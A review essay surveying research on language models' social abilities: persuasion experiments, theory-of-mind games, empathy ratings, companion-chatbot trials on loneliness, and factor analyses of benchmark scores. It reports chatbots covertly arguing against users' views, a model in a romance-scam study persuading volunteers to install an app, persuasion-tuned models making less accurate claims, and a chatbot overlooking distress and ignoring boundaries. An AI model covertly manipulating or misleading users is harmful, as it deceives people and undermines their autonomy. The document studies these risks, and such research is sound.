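The result was 0.02 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. But the studies varied a lot, and many tested conditions that don't favour AI. Of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message instead of a conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before any of the experiments with debaters.

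When Hölbling and colleagues analysed these differences together, models did relatively better in conversation than in single messages. But the analysis included only 12 comparisons, so it can easily mislead. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

Two of the seven studies found an advantage for AI in conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. People followed Claude's suggestions more often. Persuading someone in a quiz depends largely on sounding as if you know the answer, so it doesn't require much insight into the other person.

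The other study is better evidence that models persuade by understanding people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had participants debate online against either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without them, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that GPT-4 persuaded people by tailoring its arguments to them. But each comparison had only about 300 participants, and a far larger study found that personal details made little difference.

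### What does the work?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They varied several things that might make a model persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
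| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The persuasion training in the table used a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. With this method, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

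The facts-and-evidence gain is relative to a basic prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also tried strategies that depend more on the listener, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Both did worse than the basic prompt.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more checkable factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with an average gain of 0.3 points in persuasiveness. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

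The small benefit from personal information doesn't show that tailoring is unimportant, because the models without this information could still use everything the listener wrote. Suppose someone says they oppose a new railway because it would go through a nature reserve. A model that answers this objection is adapting to the listener, even if it hasn't been given their age or how they vote. The result shows only that background data adds little when the model can already respond to what the listener writes.

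Conversation does make models more persuasive. In the same study, chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Part of this could come from answering people's objections, but conversations also last longer and contain more information. Argyle and colleagues (2025), however, found that neither interaction nor targeting was much more persuasive than one generic message. A cleaner test would compare a live conversation with the same number of facts on the same topic, taken from the model's conversation with someone else.

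Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that facts are what persuade people. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that provided facts and counterarguments lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points on average, even though the researchers hadn't told it to persuade anyone. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, the effect was much smaller. Roughly halving the length of the replies didn't detectably weaken the effect, which suggests that the choice of facts matters and that the AI doesn't persuade through volume alone. Choosing a good counterargument requires understanding what someone believes, but this is fairly easy when they have just explained it.

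### Slowing the AI down

In the experiments with debaters, the models replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the AI had to roughly match the length and speed of the debaters' replies.

The model's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

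This is good evidence that speed and volume give models their edge over experts. But the slowed AI was still persuasive. It matched champion debaters who had spent eight hours in coaching, and it was about twice as persuasive as ordinary people.

The slowed AI may also have needed more facts to get the same result. Judging by the study's figures, the coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation, less than half as many as the AI. Among persuaders who made equal numbers of claims, people came out 1.4 points ahead, just short of statistical significance. The debaters may have been better at choosing the right argument or at getting on with the listener. But listening more didn't seem to explain the difference, since people who said they had relied on stories, values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts.

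### Can a model find out what the listener wants?

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that separates persuasion from understanding. A persuader decides which facts to reveal in order to get a listener to choose one of three proposals.

In one game about AI policy proposals, the persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A, but the listener initially prefers C. The listener cares about fast development, safety and public trust, and doesn't know that A would speed up development or that C would make AI less safe. Revealing those two facts makes A the best choice. If the persuader also reveals the advantages of B, the listener chooses B instead, so the persuader loses by revealing everything.

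In half of the games, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values. In the others, the persuader has to ask. The researchers compared people with OpenAI's o3 model and used three kinds of listener: a program that always makes the rational choice, people playing a role with assigned values, and people acting on their own views. These are the success rates:

| Listener | People, must ask | o3, must ask | People, can see | o3, can see |
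|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own views | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than someone revealing facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed twice as many facts. Yet o3 did at least as well as people when the listener was human. In the role-playing games, it won 51% of the time and asked only 0.4 questions per game. The human listeners often volunteered what they wanted, and may have chosen the persuader's option when they had nothing to lose by it. So o3 could persuade people without the skill it needed to persuade the program.

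The columns on the right give the best counter-evidence. When o3 had information about what the program knew and wanted, its success rate rose from 6% to 65%, so it can make good use of information about a listener's mind. When the listeners were people with their own views, the same kind of information raised its success rate from 43% to 94%. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included games they had originally excluded.

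Slater, Mecattaf and Cheke (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, also found that models have some ability to plan around other people's beliefs. The models had to make characters believe something by moving objects or sending characters into rooms, without talking to them. Creating true beliefs was easier than creating false ones for both models and people.

The failure against the rational program might not be specifically social. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have struggled to plan several steps ahead or remember what it had found out. One could check this by hiding the same kind of information in a machine, so that the player has to run tests before deciding which two parts to replace. If o3 failed at that too, the original result would be evidence about its planning rather than its understanding of people. Models newer than o3, which dates from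 April 2025, may also do better.

### Judging real arguments

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, used the same real exchanges to test how well models understand people and how well they judge which replies persuade people. They took 200 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. In one task, a model sees two replies and picks the one that changed the poster's mind. In the other, it predicts the poster's next belief, emotion and intention, choosing each from four options.

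| | Best model | Average of three people | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the reply that worked | 76% | 60% | 75% |
| Predicts belief | 83% | 70% | 85% |
| Predicts emotion | 59% | 60% | 65% |
| Predicts intention | 80.5% | 72.5% | 85% |

Always picking the longer reply scores 65.5%, more than the average person got. The researchers therefore also left out 33 discussions in which the successful reply was far longer than the other. The best model's score fell to 71%, and the longer-reply rule would fall to about 59%, so the best model is evidently using more than length.

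If judging persuasion depended mainly on understanding the listener, models that are good at predicting mental states should also be good at picking the successful reply. To some extent they are, since larger models from the same family usually improved on both tasks. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was better overall than its predecessors at predicting mental states and worse at picking the successful reply. It picked correctly 62% of the time, less often than a rule of always choosing the longer reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model on all three mental-state questions, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was the best at picking replies. The reply-picking scores are based on 200 discussions and each has a margin of error of about six points, so the differences between them may be partly chance.

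The picking task also doesn't directly test whether a model can persuade anyone, because the model only chooses between replies that other people wrote. The task includes only discussions in which the successful reply also received more upvotes, so a model could do well by predicting what Reddit users like in general. The human comparison comes from three computer science students, who each judged only 20 pairs of replies.

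### What happens outside a paid study?

In all the large experiments, people had agreed to take part and were paid for their time. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that a message has to reach people before it can change their minds. Roughly:

change in public opinion = share of people reached × average effect on them

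*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The effect on average opinion also depends on how many voters each one reaches. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 1% of voters will talk to it, it shifts average opinion by 0.1 points. An advertisement that moves people by half a point and reaches 60% of voters shifts it by 0.3 points.

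*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single, openly persuasive conversation.

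Covert persuasion may have had so little effect because the policy rarely came up. The open conversation also came after weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. Hiding the chatbot's purpose probably didn't weaken the covert persuasion, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that revealing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive, while *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference. Still, we might expect someone who understood a person well to find openings for an argument over eight weeks, and there is little sign that this chatbot did.

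The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the later policy experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. The models kept a small lead, so their effects apparently didn't fade faster than people's.

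Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if models were as persuasive in the world as in studies, we should be able to see the results, and we don't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects the ability to be hard to turn into influence. The lack of visible results is weak evidence, since successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot. But it fits the experiments, in which models persuade best when someone gives them 15 minutes of undivided attention.

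### Persuasive but less accurate

Making models more persuasive often made them less accurate. In the 2025 study, the March version of GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. The newer version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

The false claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. A Llama model told to make things up made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that models make more errors when they produce a lot of factual claims. Listeners rarely notice the errors. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to how much participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

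In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them far worse at promoting the theories. This instruction deprived them of plausible evidence without changing what they knew about people, so understanding of the listener can't explain the difference.

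### Did persuasion come first?

Altman's forecast, taken literally, is easy to satisfy. An AI with superhuman general intelligence would have to beat people at nearly everything, so AI will become superhuman at almost any single skill before then, as computers did at chess in the 1990s. Superhuman persuasion would support the idea that AI is disproportionately strong at social skills only if AI surpassed experts at persuasion well before it surpassed them at most other skills.

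Models may have overtaken debaters in persuasion months before anyone compared them, so the test dates don't establish that persuasion came slightly later than mathematics and programming. The experiments with debaters began in October 2025, by which time models had reached the level of top contestants in those two fields. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points in the earlier study, compared with 8.3 for the debaters in the later one. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different topics and control groups.

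Either way, persuasion reached expert level at around the same time as the other skills, not "well before" them. The expert comparisons also differ, because mathematicians and programmers competed at the exact task they had trained for, while champion debaters had to adapt to typing messages to strangers.

Even if models were clearly more persuasive than people, that would be ambiguous evidence about their social reasoning. A model that persuades by recalling 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes is using the same knowledge and fluency that help it in a history exam. Unlike flattery, this kind of persuasion often means contradicting listeners, which takes some skill to do without putting them off. But in the one experiment where success depended on finding out what the listener knew and wanted, o3 did worse than ordinary people.

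## How well do models build and keep relationships?

People often rate a model's written sympathy above another person's, and within a week they can come to trust a model more than a human stranger. But trials lasting several weeks have found little or no benefit to people's social lives. People can also start to feel close to a partner whose answers were written before the conversation began.

A relationship also takes more than good replies. Suppose Nadia tells a friend that her father is having an operation on Thursday. Replying kindly is easy, but a good friend also asks on Friday how it went, and apologises if they forget. They confide in Nadia in turn, and tell her when they are too tired to talk. If she starts ringing them every night and stops ringing her sister, they might encourage her to call her sister, even if they enjoy the attention.

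### Why might people get attached to a model?

A model might win Nadia's affection by reading her well, for example by noticing that she jokes when she is frightened. It might also win her over without reading her well, because it is always available, never loses patience and writes warm, fluent replies to everyone. Or the explanation may lie mostly with Nadia, since people may become attached to almost anything that answers them, especially if they want company.

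Only skill at working out what Nadia thinks and feels would be good evidence of strong social cognition. Patience and fluency would also make a model a better algebra tutor, and a readiness to become attached is a trait of people rather than of the model.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Some participants would get short stock replies, others would get warm replies that the model had written for somebody else with a similar problem, and the rest would get warm replies written for them. Then:

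readiness to attach = rise in closeness with stock replies

effect of warmth = rise with warm replies written for someone else − rise with stock replies

effect of reading the person = rise with warm replies written for them − rise with warm replies written for someone else

Suppose closeness rose by 1 point with stock replies, 1.8 points with borrowed warm replies and 2 points with personal ones. Understanding the person would then account for only 0.2 of the 2 points. Nobody seems to have run this whole experiment, but several studies cover parts of it.

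### Do people find models' replies more caring?

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences. Each account came with two sympathetic replies, one by GPT-4 and one by a person. Readers rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments. In one, the human writers were trained volunteers from a crisis helpline in Toronto. GPT-4 averaged 4.08 on a five-point scale in that experiment, and the volunteers averaged 3.47.

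Readers also chose which reply dealt better with the experience. This is how often they chose GPT-4's:

| Human writers | Readers not told who wrote each reply | Readers told |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked for compassion | 68% | 57% |
| Helpline volunteers | 74% | 62% |

Readers rated the volunteers' written replies no higher than those of the online workers, but the volunteers train for phone calls and may be better at their usual work than these results suggest. The readers were also judging sympathy for somebody else. The researchers had written the accounts, so nobody who had the problem rated the replies.

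The table also shows that GPT-4's lead shrank when readers knew which reply it had written. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) studied this effect in nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. A model wrote all the messages, but people found the same messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People apparently value sympathy partly because another person is offering it, and a model can't provide that however well it understands them.

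*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, adds that people still tend to prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they rate AI's higher or have to wait for a person. Recognisable AI style doesn't seem to explain this preference, since in *Empathy AI in healthcare* models had their largest lead in compassion on the questions where their answers were most obviously AI-written.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) suggests that models get high ratings for empathy in large part by following a formula. The researchers sorted empathic language into ten tactics and found that one template fitted 83–90% of models' replies in one sample and 60–83% in another. The replies did vary with the situation, so the researchers compare them to clichés rather than to a recorded message. They expect people to notice the pattern after several conversations. A study in which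 each person reads a few replies can't show whether people would still find the template comforting after six months.

### Becoming close to a stranger

The best evidence that building closeness doesn't require working out what the other person thinks or feels is *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, 492 students answered questions online and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some students got small-talk questions, while others got deeper ones, such as what their most treasured memory was.

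The partners weren't really there. The researchers had collected the answers in advance, some from other students and some from Google's PaLM 2, which wrote as fictional students. No partner could respond to anything the participant wrote. Participants showed how close they felt by choosing from nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost fully overlapping:

| Who wrote the answers | Questions | What participants were told | Rise in closeness (points) |
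|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Small talk | Partner is human | 0.99 |
| People | Small talk | Partner is human | 1.13 |
| AI | Deep | Partner is human | 1.33 |
| People | Deep | Partner is human | 1.07 |
| AI | Deep | Partner is AI | 1.02 |
| People | Deep | Partner is AI | 1.03 |

Closeness rose by about a point in every condition, and the partners' skill at reading participants can't explain any of the increase. The increase was almost as large after small talk, which suggests that just exchanging answers with somebody accounts for much of it. That supports the idea that people form attachments easily, though the study had no condition with curt or mechanical answers.

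The claim that AI outperformed humans applies only to the deep questions. Participants ended up at 4.48 on the nine-point scale after reading the AI's answers and at 3.85 after reading people's. With small talk, people's answers scored higher, at 4.33 to the AI's 3.82, though the difference could be due to chance. PaLM 2's answers to the deep questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and the researchers think this openness made participants feel closer. Opening up was easier for PaLM 2 because it answered as a fictional student and had nothing private to reveal.

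Warmth also seems to matter in live conversation. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes a study in which a chatbot's warm style affected closeness more than topic depth did. Deeper topics helped indirectly, because people who revealed more gave the chatbot more chances to be supportive. Replying supportively to a disclosure takes some understanding of it, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of warmth from that of understanding the person.

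*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, tested whether trust leads people to do what they are asked. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day per partner. They believed both were human, but one was a language model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the conversations were friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

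The volunteers reported more trust in the model than in the human partner. Ten of them (46%) installed the app the model recommended, and four (18%) installed the one the human recommended, but the sample was small. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training, so they weren't experienced scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing an app is a much smaller step than sending money.

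We can't tell from the experiment why the model did better. Volunteers called it a good listener and sent it 70–80% of their messages. They might have done this because it understood them, or because it always showed interest in whatever they said. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare it with a partner that was just as attentive but didn't adapt to the individual.

### Does the closeness do people any good?

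Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether a very supportive chatbot makes people less lonely, as it should if warmth is enough to sustain a relationship. The study followed 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each student either texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a caring AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

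Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot, Sam, improved students' mood after a chat and expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but it reduced loneliness no more than journaling. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were more likely to return support when they were talking to a person. Li suspects that this explains the difference, because caring for someone else makes people feel that they matter.

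That explanation fits the results, but a simpler one is that the students might become real friends with a fellow first-year student but not with Sam. The students also had many other chances to meet people, and the researchers think a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment that varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship. Relationship-seeking AI made people feel better at first, but this effect faded as the conversations went on. After a month it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Because the researchers varied the model's behaviour themselves, this is better evidence about warmth than a comparison between people who chose different chatbots.

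*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with friends and family. This suggests that the chatbot's effect depends on the user, though the same people may simply rate everything about the chatbot more highly.

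Replika wasn't especially hard to give up either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, playing word games had become more of a habit than using the chatbot.

An earlier study shows why trials like this need a comparison group. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. But the chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days, so the chatbot had some short-term benefit.

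*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, either change could have had another cause, such as the holidays.

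People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month might make someone both lonelier and likely to use the chatbot more. Few seem to have become very attached to it, as dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

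The random assignment to text or voice is more informative. For the same amount of daily use, both voices left people slightly less dependent than text did. Replies were empathetic 47% of the time in text, 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. There was no sign that the engaging voice produced more dependence than the neutral one, which we would expect if warmth alone caused dependence.

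### What happens over a year?

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 331 of these were still using chatbots. In each survey, around 40% of those 331 described the chatbot as a supportive companion. Some people evidently keep up a relationship of sorts for a year, though those who had lost interest may have been less likely to answer the second survey.

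People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey reported lower well-being, and most of the link ran through less time with other people. The effect was small. Using chatbots more intensively by one standard deviation went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14 more well-being:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations of well-being

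The second survey measured all three things at once, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and then turned to a chatbot. Some evidence suggests that the influence runs both ways. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and lonelier people turned to chatbots more.

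Research by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria found that chatbots imitating emotional intelligence can improve users' mental well-being while weakening their face-to-face relationships (Petrova, 2026, *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*). Both effects were stronger when users met the chatbot in augmented reality rather than through text. The researchers began with public comments about Replika on sites such as Reddit and Trustpilot, where people with strong feelings about a product are more likely to post.

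An assistant that answers a question about a spreadsheet can replace a chat with a colleague without having any skill as a companion, so weaker offline ties aren't necessarily a sign that models are good enough companions to compete with friends. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and saw more people in person, although 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Without AI, they asked other people for help.

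The strength of these bonds is also uncertain. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people can form meaningful connections with them, but that the studies hadn't shown these connections to be attachment in the psychological sense or a distinct addiction.

### Forgetting, missing distress and making up

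The model in the scam experiment sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice. Volunteers readily accepted forgetfulness as an excuse, probably because they thought it was human. Models may forget less as the software around them improves, and the best models in the household robot tests already remembered residents' preferences well. But judging whether Nadia wants to talk about an operation is still harder than remembering its date.

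Some failures in the four-week trial were more serious. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify the chatbot's messages, and it flagged about 4% of all messages from the neutral voice and 3% from the engaging voice for overlooking a user's distress and not suggesting that they contact someone. Since most conversations probably involved no distress, the chatbot may have missed a larger share of the cases where users were distressed, unless many of the flags were mistaken.

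The engaging voice also ignored users' boundaries in 14% of messages, compared with 3% for text. This included times when users seemed uncomfortable or needed space. The researchers suggest that the voice sometimes cut people off, so part of the problem may have been poor timing rather than poor judgment. They didn't measure how often a human listener would make the same mistakes.

There is less evidence on how well models make up after a conflict. Annotators in *Social Arena* mostly criticised how models handled tense situations, but a single reply can't show whether a relationship recovers. A better test would have a model let users down in a realistic way, such as forgetting a promise, and measure whether they trusted it again a month later. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Users would need to know they were talking to an AI, since people may forgive a friend for forgetting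 more easily than they forgive a program.

A model can also affect how users get on with other people. In the four-week trial, 23% of GPT-4o's text replies mentioned the value of human connection and 15% suggested a social activity. A good friend would encourage Nadia in the same way. But a sycophantic model that takes her side in every quarrel with her sister would tend to drive them apart.

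## Is social ability separate from general ability, and which is growing faster?

Models that do well on social tests usually do well on other tests too, and nobody has shown that the two kinds of ability are independent. Mathematics and coding have probably improved faster than social ability since 2024, though many social tests are too easy to measure the best models' progress.

If one general factor drives all of a model's scores, the model may be good at social tasks simply because it is good at most things. If social ability varies independently of other abilities, it may have a more specific cause, such as training on text about people or on human approval.

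But a general factor, like the residuals from a regression line, describes only how models differ from each other, so it can't show whether models as a group are better at social tasks than at mathematics.

### Finding a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They convert each score to a z-score, using the average and standard deviation of the models' scores rather than people's.

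Principal component analysis then looks for the weights, w, that make the following sum vary as much as possible between models, with the squared weights adding up to 1:

general score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, all the weights come out positive and this one sum captures much of the variation. In the simplest case, where every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, its share of the variation is:

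share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For ten benchmarks, the share is 10% if they are unrelated, 55% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a share of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In an analysis of four benchmarks, the share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer takes this as a sign of growing specialisation, but the 64% comes from just four models. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, so they can't show whether social ability belongs to the same factor.

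Larger samples also point to a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor explained 66%. It also describes another study, of 29 models, that found three separate factors. The result apparently depends on which models and benchmarks are included.

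### "Claudiness" and the missing social tests

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI used a wider mix of benchmarks, including computer use, games and video. The first component, a general factor, explains about half the variation in scores. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the general factor look somewhat stronger.

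The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or many unrelated abilities may rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Under the first explanation, social skill should improve whenever models do, but under the second it should improve only as far as developers work on it. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

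None of the benchmarks with large weights in either component mainly tests understanding of people, so a separate social factor could exist without appearing in the analysis. Epoch AI suggests testing its two explanations by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on follow the general factor. A new social test would be a good candidate.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a "social and ethical judgment" factor, one of eight found across 60 models and 44 tasks, but the label is weak evidence of a distinct social skill. The factor's strongest link was with a test about online comments, where its loading of 0.38 means it explained only about 14% of the variation (0.38 squared). Its next strongest positive link was with a general knowledge test. Language models also proposed the factor's name.

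### Are social scores independent of other scores?

Wang and colleagues conclude from *Social Arena* that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" (nearly unrelated) to problem solving. They cite two pairs of models whose members perform similarly in science, coding and agent work but differ substantially in social ranking.

Such pairs are easy to find even when two abilities are closely related. Among models with the same general score, the remaining spread in social scores is roughly:

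remaining spread = √(1 − r²) × spread among all models

With a correlation of 0.8, the spread in one ability after accounting for the other is still 60% of the original. To show that the abilities are unrelated, the researchers would have to report a correlation near zero across all 15 models. That is unlikely, because the smaller models came last on the researchers' leaderboard.

Li and colleagues make a similar claim based on DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model, which had nearly the same rating from chatbot users but differed by 24.2 points on *AwarenessBench*. This is only one pair of models, and the score combines social awareness with three other kinds of awareness. The gap is also larger than the 20.3 points separating the best and worst models on the full benchmark, so it may have been calculated from the smaller set of questions that people answered.

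Scores on a newer test are more consistent with a general factor. *ZenGen* (2026) introduces SoMBench, which has 3,481 questions about mental states, social interaction and norms. Alibaba's Qwen3 models improved steadily with size, from 42.7% for the smallest to 51.9% for the largest, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took the top three places. We wouldn't expect this order if social ability had little to do with general ability.

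Social ability may be more closely tied to performance on some kinds of test than on others. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models on two large question-and-answer benchmarks and several language games, such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain others. Emotional intelligence correlated significantly with success in the games but not with performance on the benchmarks. Theory of mind was also more closely linked to the games. If this is right, the general factors researchers extract from ordinary benchmarks may miss part of social ability.

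But eight models form only 28 pairs. With no ties, the kind of correlation the researchers used is significant if two tests rank 23 pairs in the same order, but not if they agree on only 22, so whether emotional intelligence appears related to the benchmarks could depend on a single pair. Working memory showed the same pattern as emotional intelligence, so the games may be distinctive because they last several turns, not because they are social. Momentè and colleagues call the analysis speculative.

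### Does learning to reason help with people?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them largely on mathematics and coding problems whose answers can be checked. If social ability depends on general reasoning, this training should also improve their answers to social questions.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning models with plain ones on three theory-of-mind tests. HiToM has nested beliefs and characters who deceive each other, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. In each cell, the plain model's score comes first:

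| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 61% → 75% | 82% → 82% | 80% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69% → 55% | 78% → 75% | 76% → 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 56% → 48% | 71% → 65% | 67% → 73% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 59% → 68% | 73% → 71% | 75% → 78% |

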